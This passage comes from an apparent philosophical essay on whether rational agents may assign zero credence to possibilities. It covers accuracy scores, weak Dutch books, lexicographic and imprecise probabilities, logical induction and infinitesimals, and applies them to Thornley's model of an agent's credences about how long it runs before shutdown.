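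- Aaron Bronfman suggests comparing only the rules that an agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield answers that this depends on what the agent believes about its abilities. A parent who thinks they will be certain their child is the best player on the team, whatever the evidence, would then have to be certain of it, even if they later turned out to be quite capable of judging fairly.
- The externalist can deny that maximising expected accuracy makes a rule rational. Schoenfield thinks this is the most promising reply, though much of the accuracy programme would go with it.

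Bronfman's restriction seems reasonable for predictions about artificial agents, because developers can only deploy agents that follow rules the agents are able to follow. But it probably makes those agents less predictable, because, as Schoenfield notes, the best rule for an agent with limited abilities will be messy and will vary from one agent to another.

The objection about true evidence may be easier to answer, because Pettigrew (2020) extends the dominance argument to agents that might become certain of something false.

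None of this gives an agent with zero credence in a lifespan a reason to raise that credence. Schoenfield's rule is still a form of conditioning, and the agent gives positive credence in advance to learning P, so by the persistence proof the credence in that lifespan stays at zero.

### Why accuracy permits zeros

So far, accuracy supports conditioning, with qualifications. It gives no direct dominance argument against zeros, because no rival is certain to be more accurate than an agent whose probabilities include one. In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues proved that, for strictly proper scores of the kind Pettigrew and Briggs use, nothing even weakly dominates a probability function.

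Suppose q weakly dominated p. Then q would never be more inaccurate than p, so an agent with credences p would expect q to score at least as well as p. But by strict propriety, that agent expects p to score better than any rival, so q cannot weakly dominate p. The argument also applies to probability functions with zeros.

The table below compares an agent that is certain of the first of two outcomes with two agents that keep some credence in the second. It also includes the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the credence the agent gave to the outcome that occurred.

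| Credences | Brier, first occurs | Brier, second occurs | Logarithmic, first occurs | Logarithmic, second occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| (0.999999, 0.000001) | 0.000000000002 | 1.999996 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.0002 | 1.9602 | 0.01005 | 4.6 |

If the first outcome occurs, the agent who was certain of it has a perfect score, which no other credences can match. So no other credences dominate the agent's, even under the logarithmic score, which gives the agent infinite error if the second outcome occurs.

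Zero isn't special under the Brier score. Raising an agent's credence in the second outcome from zero to 0.01 increases the agent's penalty by 0.0002 if the first outcome occurs and reduces it by 0.0398 if the second does. The agent will expect 0.01 to be more accurate than zero only if they think the second outcome has more than a 0.5% chance.

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for zero credence in an outcome that occurs, but a finite penalty for any positive credence. Anyone who thinks the second outcome has any chance of occurring will therefore expect the certain agent's inaccuracy to be infinite. But the certain agent gives that outcome no weight, so it expects a perfect score and has no reason to change unless it cares about how badly it could do in a case that it thinks won't happen.

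An agent that cared only about worst-case accuracy would avoid credences of zero, but it would also avoid almost all other credences. With two possible lifespans, the credences with the best worst case are 0.5 and 0.5, on either score. If those lifespans were one timestep and a billion, the agent would have to be equally confident in each. Pettigrew has used this kind of reasoning to defend the principle of indifference, on which an agent without evidence should spread its credence evenly.

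*Taking risks and picking posteriors* describes a less extreme rule, perhaps the nearest thing to an accuracy argument against zeros. The rule generalises Leonid Hurwicz's criterion and applies to an agent that has no evidence yet. The agent assigns a weight to each case, ranked from best to worst, then picks the credences with the best weighted score. If there are two lifespans and it gives the best case a weight of 0.9 and the worst 0.1, it can have credence 0.9 in either lifespan and 0.1 in the other. Any positive weight on the worst case rules out a credence of zero, even on the Brier score.

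With three lifespans and weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, however, credences of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 are permissible. The weights express an attitude to risk, and accuracy alone doesn't require an agent to give its worst case any weight. So this rule excludes zeros only for agents that already give their worst case some weight. It also covers only initial credences. Pettigrew recommends conditioning after that, and an agent that became certain of what would happen under one action could acquire new zeros.

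A common defence of strict propriety even implies that competent agents must sometimes have credences of zero. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out James Joyce's argument that every probability function is the uniquely rational response to some evidence, namely learning that the function gives the objective chances. If "every" includes functions with zeros, an agent that learned that some lifespan had no chance of occurring should give it a credence of zero.

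An agent's designer may think a lifespan is possible even when the agent gives it zero credence. By the logarithmic score, a designer who gives that lifespan even a one-in-a-trillion chance will expect the agent to be infinitely inaccurate. If developers trained an agent's forecasts with this score, training would also push the agent away from exact zeros for any lifespan that occurred. But if a lifespan never occurred in training, the agent would never incur the infinite error, and it would score slightly better each time it moved its credence in that lifespan closer to zero.

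## The betting argument against assigning zero

Accuracy gives no general reason to avoid credences of zero, so Thornley's case against them rests on the bets that an agent with these credences would take. Philosophers have used such bets to argue for regularity since the 1950s.

Suppose an agent gives credence 0 to a proposition X that could still be true. The agent's fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if X is true is then £0, so it finds giving the ticket away acceptable. If it does, it pays out £1 if X is true and nothing if X is false. It may lose and cannot gain, so this single bet is a weak Dutch book. In Thornley's story, God offers the agent the same bet, but the stake is everything the agent has.

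Skyrms gave the argument in 1980, and Easwaran traces earlier versions to Robert Stalnaker in 1970 and to Kemeny and Abner Shimony in 1955. De Finetti required only that a bookmaker's prices never expose the bookmaker to a sure loss. As Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna (2018) explain in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, this is an odd standard for a bookmaker, since it allows prices that can lose money but never make any. Shimony's stricter standard, now known as strict coherence, is that any set of bets that could lose the agent money must also be able to make the agent money. Shimony called this "coherence" and Kemeny called it "strict fairness", according to Ian Hacking's *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968).

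### The theorem for finitely many possibilities

Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, and the agent has a credence in every proposition that "and", "or" and "not" can build from them. Its credences are then strictly coherent if and only if they obey the probability axioms and are regular. Shimony proved that strictly coherent credences must be regular. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse.

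The free ticket on X shows why credences with a zero fail the test. For the converse, suppose every possibility has a positive probability, and take any set of bets at the agent's own prices. Each bet is fair, so the gains and losses from the whole set, weighted by the probability of each possibility, average to zero. If the agent loses money in one possibility, it must gain money in another, because otherwise the average would be negative.

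This protection can be very small. An agent with credence one in a million that its life has length 2 will sell, for £1, a ticket that pays £1 million if it does. The agent then either gains £1 or loses £999,999, and the possible gain of £1 is enough to make it strictly coherent. An agent with credence zero would sell the same ticket for nothing.

Shimony's *Coherence and the axioms of confirmation* (1955) concerns how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. To match the stricter standard, Shimony strengthened one of the usual axioms so that a hypothesis gets probability 1 given some evidence only if the evidence logically entails it. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) calls the added requirement "highly controversial". If this requirement applied to an agent's actions, Thornley's conclusion would follow immediately. Pressing a button never logically entails that the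 agent won't run for exactly ten timesteps, so a lifespan of ten timesteps would need a positive probability given every action.

### Zeros that the agent never states

An agent can be committed to assigning zero to a proposition without having a credence of zero in anything. Pettigrew gives an example in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018). Suppose an agent's only credences are 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will rain and be hot tomorrow. Any way of extending these credences to "rain without heat" must give it zero, because the credences in rain with heat and rain without heat must add up to 0.5, and rain with heat already has 0.5.

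There are two ways to bet against this agent. One is to assume that its credences commit it to pricing a ticket on rain without heat at zero, and ask for that ticket. The other uses only the credences it has. The agent sells a ticket for £5 that pays £10 if it rains, and buys a ticket for £5 that pays £10 if it rains and is hot.

| Tomorrow | Rain ticket, sold for £5 | Rain-and-heat ticket, bought for £5 | Net result |
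|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and heat | −£5 | +£5 | £0 |
| Rain without heat | −£5 | −£5 | −£10 |
| No rain | +£5 | −£5 | £0 |

Pettigrew proves that if no regular probability function agrees with an agent's credences, then some set of bets at the agent's own prices loses money in at least one possible world and makes money in none.

The proof is geometric. One axis shows the agent's credence in rain, and the other shows its credence in rain and heat. Each world is a point, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Rain and heat is (1, 1), rain without heat is (1, 0), and no rain is (0, 0). De Finetti observed that credences obey the axioms if and only if they are a weighted average of these points, and so lie in the triangle the points form. Regular credences give every corner some weight, so they lie strictly inside the triangle. The agent's credences, (0.5, 0.5), lie on the edge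 between "no rain" and "rain and heat", so they give no weight to rain without heat.

The direction (−10, 10), for example, is at right angles to that edge and points out of the triangle. The two numbers are the stakes for selling a £10 ticket on rain and buying a £10 ticket on rain and heat. The combined payout is the same everywhere along the edge, so in the worlds at its two ends the tickets pay what they cost. At the third corner, which lies behind the edge, they pay £10 less. With more propositions the triangle becomes a solid with many faces, and the supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees that a suitable direction exists.

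Nau had proved a similar theorem, which also covers conditional bets, in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* (1981). Nau counts an outcome as implicitly assigned zero probability if every distribution that fits the agent's prices gives it zero. Some combination of bets loses the agent money in every such outcome and breaks even in the rest. Flaminio, in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*, extends the geometric result to propositions that can be partly true.

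Hidden zeros matter for lifespans because few agents will have a separate credence in every length. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that it will run for at most nine timesteps and credence 0.5 that it will run for at most ten. Together, these imply credence zero that it will run for exactly ten. If the agent sells a £10 ticket on "at most ten" for £5 and buys a £10 ticket on "at most nine" for £5, it loses £10 if it runs for exactly ten timesteps and breaks even otherwise.

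The conditional version is closer to Thornley's claim. Suppose the agent gives length 10 zero probability given action b and hasn't decided whether to do b. It will give away a ticket that pays £1 if its life has length 10, provided the bet is called off if it doesn't do b. The agent loses £1 if it does b and runs for ten timesteps, and breaks even otherwise. So the betting argument can begin before the agent acts, without assuming that the agent later conditions on what it did.

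### Whether the agent has to accept

An ordinary Dutch book costs the agent money whatever happens, while the free ticket costs it money only if X is true. Easwaran thinks it would be too lenient to reply that only sure losses are irrational. People often risk losing money, but usually for the chance of a gain, and this agent gets nothing in return. Refusing the ticket would leave it £1 better off if X is true and no worse off otherwise, so refusing weakly dominates accepting.

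However, a credence of zero doesn't require the agent to give the ticket away. Pettigrew assumes only that its credences permit this, because giving the ticket away and keeping it have the same expected value. Easwaran proposes the weaker premise that a rational agent accepts bets it expects to gain from and rejects bets it expects to lose on. When a bet's expected value is zero, the agent can consider something else, such as which option could turn out badly. It can then refuse to give the ticket away and keep its credence of zero.

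The ordinary Dutch-book argument still works after this change. Earlier, an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain paid $1.10 for two tickets that were together worth $1. If the bookmaker takes a cent off each price, the agent expects to gain from both purchases and still loses 8 cents. The same adjustment doesn't work with the ticket on X, because if the buyer pays even a penny for it, the agent gains a penny when X is false, so the bet is no longer a weak Dutch book.

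A defender could insist that every bet has a fair price, at which the agent is equally happy to buy or sell. But Easwaran's agent would happily take a ticket on X for nothing and would sell one for any positive sum, so no price is exactly fair, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that.

Thornley is predicting behaviour, so the question is how agents will settle ties. On his account of preference, an agent with no way to break the tie will sometimes take God's bet and sometimes refuse it. Even taking it sometimes is bad when the agent is staking everything it has. But an agent that does well at other things might well have learned to turn down risks that bring it nothing.

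### What counts as a possible loss

By its own credences, the agent has no reason to worry about the loss. If a set of bets at its prices can never make the agent money and has an expected value of zero, the agent must give zero probability to every outcome in which it loses. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017) describe this in *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions* as a kind of protection against real losses, though only in the agent's own evaluation.

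Whether this answers the argument depends on which outcomes count as possible. Pettigrew leaves open whether the possible worlds are all the logically possible ones or only those consistent with the agent's evidence, and each choice gives a different version of regularity. Easwaran uses what he calls doxastic possibility, which covers whatever the agent hasn't ruled out.

An agent that gives a lifespan zero credence isn't clearly inconsistent, whether or not it has ruled that lifespan out. If it hasn't ruled it out, it can see that the free bet might cost it money, so it has a reason to break the tie by refusing. If it has, it sees no way to lose, and accepting the bet doesn't conflict with anything it believes.

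A designer who thinks the lifespan could happen still has good reason to complain, and this is probably the complaint that matters to Thornley, since competence is about results. But the fault is then a mistaken belief about the world, and agents can also make serious mistakes with credences of 0.01. The agent may also be right. In a grid without chance, an agent that is rightly certain that leaving the button alone gives length 2 loses nothing by giving away tickets on length 3.

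### Breaking ties with a second distribution

In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, the economists Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) give a precise model of an agent that breaks ties in this way. They start from the fact that ordinary expected utility theory lets people choose weakly dominated options. Forbidding zero probabilities would prevent this, but they think it would be too restrictive, because it would exclude many of the equilibria that game theorists study, in which each player is certain what the others will do.

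Instead, they give the agent a list of probability distributions in order of priority. The agent compares two options by their expected utilities under the first distribution. If these are equal, it uses the second, and so on down the list, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second.

Their example is a die that might land on an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the eight corners 1/8. One bet pays $1 if the die lands on face 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. Under the first distribution both bets are worth a sixth of a dollar, and the second distribution breaks the tie in favour of the bet that includes the edges. If the prize for face 1 rises to $1.01, the agent switches to the first bet, because the first distribution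 now favours it and there is no tie to break. The agent therefore treats an edge as possible but infinitely less likely than a face.

If every possibility has a positive probability somewhere in the list, the agent never chooses a weakly dominated option. The dominating option does at least as well under every distribution, and strictly better under any distribution that gives positive probability to a case where the two differ.

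Suppose the grid agent has two probability distributions and uses the second to break ties. The first gives length 2 probability 1, and the second gives length 3 probability 0.7 and length 4 probability 0.3. The agent is asked to give away a ticket that pays £100 if the length is 3. Its expected loss is zero under the first distribution and £70 under the second, so it refuses. The finite theorem assumes that an agent will sell at the price set by its first credence, which here is zero. This agent won't, so it avoids the weak Dutch book even though its first distribution gives length 3 probability zero.

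The list also determines what the agent believes after a surprise, since the agent moves to the second distribution if it is still running after timestep 2. But like an agent with a Popper function, it still assigns length 3 zero probability after any message that had positive probability under the first distribution.

Lexicographic agents can avoid Dutch books. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani consider an agent that makes a series of discoveries about the world and is offered a bet after each one. They count a series of bets as a Dutch book if its expected payoff, calculated with the true probabilities of the discoveries in each state of the world, is negative in at least one state and positive in none. An agent avoids every such Dutch book if and only if its beliefs all come from a single list of this kind, updated with those true probabilities. The top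 distribution may contain zeros. However, Catonini and Lanzani assume that the agent turns down any bet with zero expected value, and Thornley's critics would want to assume the same.

### Bets for a penny

The lexicographic agent refuses Thornley's bet against length 3 as he describes it, but it would accept if God also offered it a penny for taking the bet. The first distribution would then give the bet an expected value of one penny, so the agent would accept without consulting the second distribution, however much it stood to lose.

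An agent can face bets like these without a bookmaker. Suppose it can save its work in a way that helps only if shutdown comes after exactly ten timesteps, and its first distribution assigns that lifespan probability zero. If saving takes no time away from its task, the second distribution leads it to save. If saving takes even one second that it could spend on its task, it doesn't save, even if it could lose a year's work.

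Timothy Williamson has used a gruesome version of this argument, in which someone who is maximally confident in a proposition should accept a penny now in exchange for being tortured if the proposition turns out to be false. Easwaran replies that the argument proves too much, since it would also count against credences very slightly below 1. He adds that people may not judge extreme payoffs by expected utility alone, so we should test our intuitions on bets with small stakes.

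He seems right that zero and a very small credence differ little in practice. An agent that gave the lifespan a credence of one in a trillion would take the penny unless it stood to lose more than £10 billion. Even at one in a million, it would spend a second saving its work only if it could lose more than a million seconds of work, or about twelve days, and most users would want it to be more careful than that.

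So an agent needs enough credence in a lifespan for the stakes it will face, just as it needs enough to learn from the evidence it will get. A positive credence may still be too small. If the stakes are always modest and the first distribution is nearly always right, a lexicographic agent could be perfectly competent even if that distribution gives the lifespan zero credence.

Such an agent would be a problem for Thornley because its first distribution gives some lifespans zero probability under some actions but not others. By his definition, it therefore doesn't always choose between same-length lotteries. He could change the definition to count a length whenever any distribution in the list gives it positive probability. The agent has well-defined expectations conditional on each of those lengths, which the proof of Neutrality needs. But ILPACS, the condition against costly shifts, covers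 only ordinary probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the proof would also need a new version of that condition.

### Agents with a range of credences

The arguments so far give the agent one exact credence in each lifespan, but an agent with little evidence might have a range. Suppose its credence in length 10 ranges from 0 to 0.1. The lower number is the most it would pay for a £1 ticket on length 10, and the upper number is the least it would sell one for. It won't sell a ticket for less than 10p, so it turns down God's bet without having to break a tie. Thornley's definition doesn't settle whether this agent gives length 10 positive probability.

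Corsato and colleagues study weak Dutch books against agents like this, and one of their cases applies easily to lifespans. Suppose an agent's lower credences are 0.4 in length 1 and 0.6 in length 2, and length 3 is also possible. The agent will pay 40p and 60p for £1 tickets on the first two. It breaks even if its life has length 1 or 2, and loses £1 if the length is 3. Neither credence is extreme, but together they leave nothing for length 3. If the lower credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the tickets would cost 90p and the agent might gain 10p, so this pair of bets wouldn't be a weak Dutch book.

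An agent with exact credences can give zero probability to losing on a weak Dutch book. Corsato and colleagues show that this is less reassuring under less demanding standards of coherence. If the agent with a range of 0 to 0.1 gave away a ticket on length 10, its credence that it would lose money could be as high as 0.1.

They also extend strict coherence to ranges, and prove that an agent meets the extended standard if and only if no possible proposition, including conditional ones, has a lower credence of zero. An agent with a range of 0 to 0.1 fails this test. But the test has the agent sell at its lower price, and on the usual reading of these prices an agent with a range wouldn't do that. So failing the test seems less serious than accepting bets that can only lose.

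### The non-dogmatism theorem

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave another betting argument against assigning zero in *Logical Induction* (2016), which is about uncertainty about mathematical claims. In their setup, a theorem prover publishes more results every day, and an algorithm posts a price for each mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true.

A companion paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), gives the standard the prices have to meet. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. Roughly, a trader exploits them if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. A profit counts as possible if it is compatible with everything the theorem prover has published so far. For any such theorem prover, some computable algorithm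 meets this standard.

By the non-dogmatism theorem, a logical inductor's price for a sentence tends to zero only if the theorem prover's axioms refute the sentence, and to $1 only if they prove it. To see why, suppose the price of some sentence tends to zero though the axioms don't refute it. A trader buys one share for at most 50 cents, another when the price has fallen to 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on.

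| Shares bought | Most it paid for the latest share | Most it has spent in all | Value if the sentence is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | $0.50 | $1 |
| 2 | 25 cents | $0.75 | $2 |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | $0.875 | $3 |
| 10 | about 0.1 cents | about $0.999 | $10 |

The trader never spends more than $1 in total. The theorem prover's output never rules out that the sentence is true, so the possible value of the shares keeps growing. The trader therefore exploits the prices, so the algorithm isn't a logical inductor.

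This argument doesn't depend on how the seller breaks ties. If the trader paid double the posted price for each share, the seller would expect to gain from every sale, and the trader would still spend at most $2. The trades are much like the bet for a penny, because the seller collects a small fixed sum in total while its risk grows forever. An agent with credence zero has no limit on how many shares it would sell for each dollar it received, whereas an agent that kept its credence at one in a trillion would never sell more than a trillion.

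But the theorem is about the long run. The standard allows a price of zero on a single day, and it doesn't require prices to change by conditioning, so the algorithm can raise the price the next day. The trader has unlimited time if the sentence is never refuted, but once an agent has started its eleventh timestep, everyone knows that its life won't have length 10, and shares in that lifespan are worthless. The theorem gives no minimum price for the ten timesteps before that, when the agent would have to decide whether to save its work.

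## Infinitely many possibilities

An agent with finitely many possibilities can give each of them positive credence. With infinitely many, this may be impossible, and such cases are a main source of objections to regularity. If no lifespan is the longest, there are infinitely many lifespans too, so it matters which infinite sets make it impossible to give every possibility positive credence.

### How many outcomes can have positive probability

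A set is countable if someone could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out, even if the numbering never ended. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not. Georg Cantor proved that every numbered list of them leaves some out.

If only one outcome in a set can happen and each has a real-number probability, at most two can have a probability of 1/2 or more, since three such probabilities would add up to at least 3/2. In general, at most n can have a probability of 1/n or more, because n + 1 such probabilities would add up to at least (n + 1)/n, which is greater than 1.

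We can list the outcomes with positive probability by writing down any with probability 1, then any others with probability at least 1/2, then any others with at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds finitely many outcomes, and every outcome with positive probability eventually gets listed, because every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n. So at most countably many outcomes have positive probability.

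No matter how an agent spreads its credence over uncountably many mutually exclusive outcomes, all but countably many of them get zero, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the outcomes are equally likely.

### Darts and endless coin tosses

In the standard example, which Hájek uses in *Staying Regular?*, a dart is thrown at random at the real numbers from 0 to 1. There are uncountably many points where it could land, so most must have probability zero. If the throw favours no part of the interval, they all do. Easwaran shows this with narrow strips. The dart has a 1/n chance of landing in a strip that takes up 1/n of the target, and a single point fits inside strips of every width. The point's probability is therefore below 1/n for every n, and the only real number it can be is zero. By countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to countably many exclusive outcomes, the chance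 that the dart hits some rational number or other is also zero, although it could hit one.

Another example is a fair coin tossed forever. The first ten tosses all land heads with probability 1/1,024, and the first n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Heads on every toss is less likely than any of these, so its probability is zero. Every other infinite sequence also has probability zero, yet some sequence has to occur.

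Nobody will ever toss a coin forever or throw a perfectly precise dart. Easwaran therefore adds a more realistic case, the exact value of a physical constant. Experiments narrow the value to a range, but a scientist can't give a positive real-valued credence to every number in that range.

### The repair by infinitesimals

Lewis and Skyrms both proposed in 1980 that these outcomes have infinitesimal probabilities, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They relied on Abraham Robinson's 1960s proof that a consistent number system, the hyperreals, contains such numbers.

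Robinson's result follows from the compactness theorem in logic, by which a whole set of statements can be true together if every finite selection from it can. We start with all the true statements of ordinary arithmetic about the real numbers. We then add a new symbol c, the statement that c is greater than 0, and, for each positive real number, the statement that c is less than that number. Any finite selection of these statements is true if c stands for a small enough positive real number. So, by the theorem, there is a number system in which c is positive and smaller than every positive real number. This system obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so 2c is larger than c, and 1/c is infinitely large.

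The countability proof doesn't apply to hyperreal probabilities, because it assumes that every positive probability is at least 1/n for some ordinary positive integer n. In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used hyperreals to assign a positive probability to every point where a fair dart could land.

*Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2016) defends a more general theory. Its probability functions combine regularity with "perfect additivity", which extends the addition rule to infinite collections of any size. In a fair case, the probability of a set of outcomes is its size divided by the size of the whole space, with size measured so that a set is always larger than any of its proper parts. Ordinary cases keep their usual probabilities. In *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011), for example, a particular result for n coin tosses still has probability 1/2ⁿ.

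An agent with infinitesimal credences would refuse to bet against a landing point for nothing, since the bet has an infinitesimally negative expected value. But it would take the bet if paid a penny, because a penny outweighs any infinitesimal expected loss. Easwaran also showed that evidence with an ordinary positive probability won't raise an infinitesimal credence to a non-infinitesimal one. So this repair would satisfy regularity but give the agent little of the protection that made regularity attractive.

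### A run of heads that starts one toss later

In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals don't help with the endless coin tosses anyway. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins once a second forever, starting the first coin at second 1 and the second coin at second 2. Consider three events:

- A₁: the first coin lands heads on every toss.
- A₂: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
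- B: the second coin lands heads on every toss.

A₁ requires A₂ and one more head, so P(A₁) = ½P(A₂). A₂ and B each consist of heads on a fair coin at seconds 2, 3, 4 and so on, so they should have the same probability. B and A₁ should also have the same probability, because both are endless runs of heads from a coin's first toss, and starting a second later shouldn't matter. Together, these equalities give P(A₁) = ½P(A₁), so P(A₁) = 0. The same arithmetic holds for hyperreals.

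Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that A₁ and B differ physically. The second coin's tosses take up only some of the seconds that the first coin's do, so B might be more likely than A₁. In *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, Parker thinks this fits poorly with physics, since we normally assume that the laws of nature don't change from one second to the next. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Howson keeps regularity and takes the argument to show that a familiar property of shifted sequences of independent tosses fails with infinitesimals.

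Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, offer a defence based on how we represent a vast number of tosses. Williamson numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and removing the first leaves a sequence with exactly the same structure. We could instead let the number of tosses be an infinitely large hyperreal whole number H. Heads on every toss then has probability 1/2ᴴ, and heads on every toss after the first has probability 1/2ᴴ⁻¹, which is twice as much. The shorter run is more likely, just as nine heads in a row are more likely than ten, and neither probability has to be zero.

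This is a reasonable way to model a very long series of tosses, but it changes Williamson's story. Bottazzi and Katz accept that his tosses, one for each ordinary whole number, don't form a sequence of length H. An agent could still wonder how likely it is that all of his tosses land heads, and Easwaran shows that this probability can't be calculated within the hyperreals. Heads on all H tosses would guarantee heads on all the ordinary ones, so the ordinary run must have a probability of at least 1/2ᴴ. For any infinitesimal, there is some H for which 1/2ᴴ is larger. The probability would then have to exceed every infinitesimal while staying below every positive real, and no hyperreal does both.

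Easwaran prefers to keep the credences of zero and distinguish A₁ from A₂ in another way. A₂ happens in every possibility in which A₁ happens, and also in some in which A₁ doesn't, so an agent can regard A₂ as likelier while giving both a credence of zero.

### Rotating a set of spokes

Parker's own objection concerns a single dart throw, so it avoids worries about endless tosses. It starts with a line from the centre of a dartboard to its rim. Rotating this line by one radian (about 57 degrees) gives a second spoke, rotating that by one radian gives a third, and so on forever. No two spokes coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns.

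If we now rotate the whole set of spokes by one radian, each spoke moves to the position of the next and none moves into the position of the first, so the rotated set is the original set without its first spoke. By regularity, the dart has a positive probability of landing on the part of that spoke that the rotated set leaves out, so it is more likely to hit the original set than the rotated one. Hence no regular probability function that covers these sets can always assign a set and its rotations the same probability, however badly the player aims.

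A defender can't answer Parker's similar construction on a line by saying that a whole should be more likely than its part. Parker cuts the set into small pieces and shifts each piece far enough that the shifted copy doesn't overlap the original. At least one piece must then differ in probability from its copy, although the two have the same shape and neither contains the other. If these probabilities are physical chances, it seems that either the laws of nature treat some places differently from others or something besides those laws fixes the chances.

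Alexander Pruss makes a related complaint, quoted by Bottazzi and Katz, that anyone who insists on regularity has to give up symmetry in some cases and keep it in others, in ways that look ad hoc. He also argues that infinitesimal probabilities contain more information than any plausible constraints could settle. Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, discusses a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Its infinitesimal probabilities depend on which of many mathematical objects, called free ultrafilters, we use to construct them. We can model the lottery as having an infinitely large number of tickets, H. If H is even, odd and even tickets are equally likely to win, but if H is odd, there is one more odd ticket, so an odd winner is very slightly more likely. The description of the lottery doesn't determine whether H is even or odd.

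Bottazzi and Katz reply that a physical spinner needn't be symmetrical under every rotation by a real-numbered angle, so we may give up some symmetry to get regularity. They also argue that the usual approach, which measures sets of points by Lebesgue measure (the standard generalisation of length), has no unique model. Given the usual axioms of set theory, Lebesgue measure has many extensions that keep its symmetries and cover more sets.

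Neither side has a unique model, but this seems to be a bigger problem for the infinitesimal models. All extensions of Lebesgue measure agree on every set it already covers, including all points, all intervals and Parker's spokes. The infinitesimal models can disagree about something as simple as whether odd and even tickets are equally likely. These disagreements are infinitesimal, though, so they would rarely affect a choice with ordinary stakes, and someone who wants infinitesimals only as a convenient way to calculate may not mind them.

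### Larger sets and finer numbers

Hájek argues that even the hyperreals cannot always give every point a positive probability. Suppose the dart lands on a hyperreal number between 0 and 1. Each point now lies within strips of every infinitesimal width, so if a strip's probability is its width, the point's probability must be smaller than every positive infinitesimal in the system, which again makes it zero. A defender could move to a still finer number system, but Hájek could then throw the dart at that one, in what he calls a kind of arms race.

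Pruss proved that the critic can always win it, without assuming that the dart is fair. If the set of outcomes is larger than the set of available probability values, regularity fails. To see why, start with no outcomes and add them one by one, continuing past infinity if necessary. By regularity, each addition must raise the probability of the collection, so every stage needs a new value. Eventually there are no values left. (This assumes that every collection along the way has a probability.)

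The defender can choose a separate number system to suit each set of outcomes. Hájek objects that this is a large departure from standard probability theory, which fixes the possible probability values in advance, and that it leaves unclear what the addition rule would be. That seems a fair objection to a general theory of probability. It is less of a problem for a single agent with a known set of possibilities, though Hájek suspects that there may be too many possibilities to form a set.

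Easwaran has a different objection, which is that no physical agent could have hyperreal credences in ordinary propositions, such as where a dart will land. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent's credences depend entirely on physical facts.
2. The function from physical facts to credences isn't so complex that standard set theory, without the axiom of choice, leaves its existence open.
3. Real numbers can describe all physical quantities.
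4. Without the axiom of choice, standard set theory can't settle whether any function takes real numbers as inputs and gives nonstandard hyperreals, such as infinitesimals, as outputs.

The axiom of choice implies that certain mathematical objects exist without providing a way to construct them. Easwaran accepts its use in mathematics, but doubts that the link between a brain and its credences depends on it. No physical fact seems able to make an agent's credence one particular infinitesimal rather than another.

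The third premise could be false. Easwaran accepts that if voltages could take hyperreal values, a credence might be the exact voltage across part of a brain. Bottazzi and Katz point to a version of the theory that adds the word "standard" to the language of set theory, and in which some real numbers are themselves infinitesimal. This might weaken the contrast between real and hyperreal credences, but it would not explain what makes an agent's credence one infinitesimal rather than another. The argument looks strong for a digital agent, since its memory holds finitely many bits and nothing about the agent seems to require infinitesimals.

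### Trajectory-lengths

These difficulties don't arise for trajectory-lengths. Timesteps come one after another, so the possible lengths are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is a countable list. The countability proof therefore allows every length to have a positive probability. For example, length n can have probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so that length 1 gets 1/4, length 2 gets 1/8 and length 3 gets 1/16. The probabilities of all the finite lengths add up to 1/2, and the other 1/2 can go to the possibility that the agent is never shut down.

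Thornley's trajectories all end in shutdown, so strictly they don't include an endless life. An agent that was sure it would be shut down eventually could double the other probabilities. But it may be wise to include the endless life. Wenmackers (2024), in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, notes that models with an infinitely long future typically give it probability zero, even though it could become actual. For example, if an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of shutdown after every timestep, then every finite length has a positive probability but running forever has probability zero. The agent can correct this by keeping a little credence in the hypothesis that its off-switch is permanently broken.

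The probabilities in the first construction shrink very quickly. Other probabilities shrink more slowly, such as 1/(2n(n + 1)), which also add up to 1/2 over all lengths.

| Length n | Probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | Probability 1/(2n(n + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 0.0005 | about 0.0045 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10^-31 | about 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10^-302 | about 0.0000005 |

Both columns are regular, but agents using them would learn at quite different speeds. If each observation favours length 100 by a factor of 1,000, an agent using the second column would think that length likely after two observations, while an agent using the first would need eleven. A computer that stored the first column in the usual 64-bit format would round the probabilities to zero somewhere beyond length 1,000, because the format can't represent positive numbers that small.

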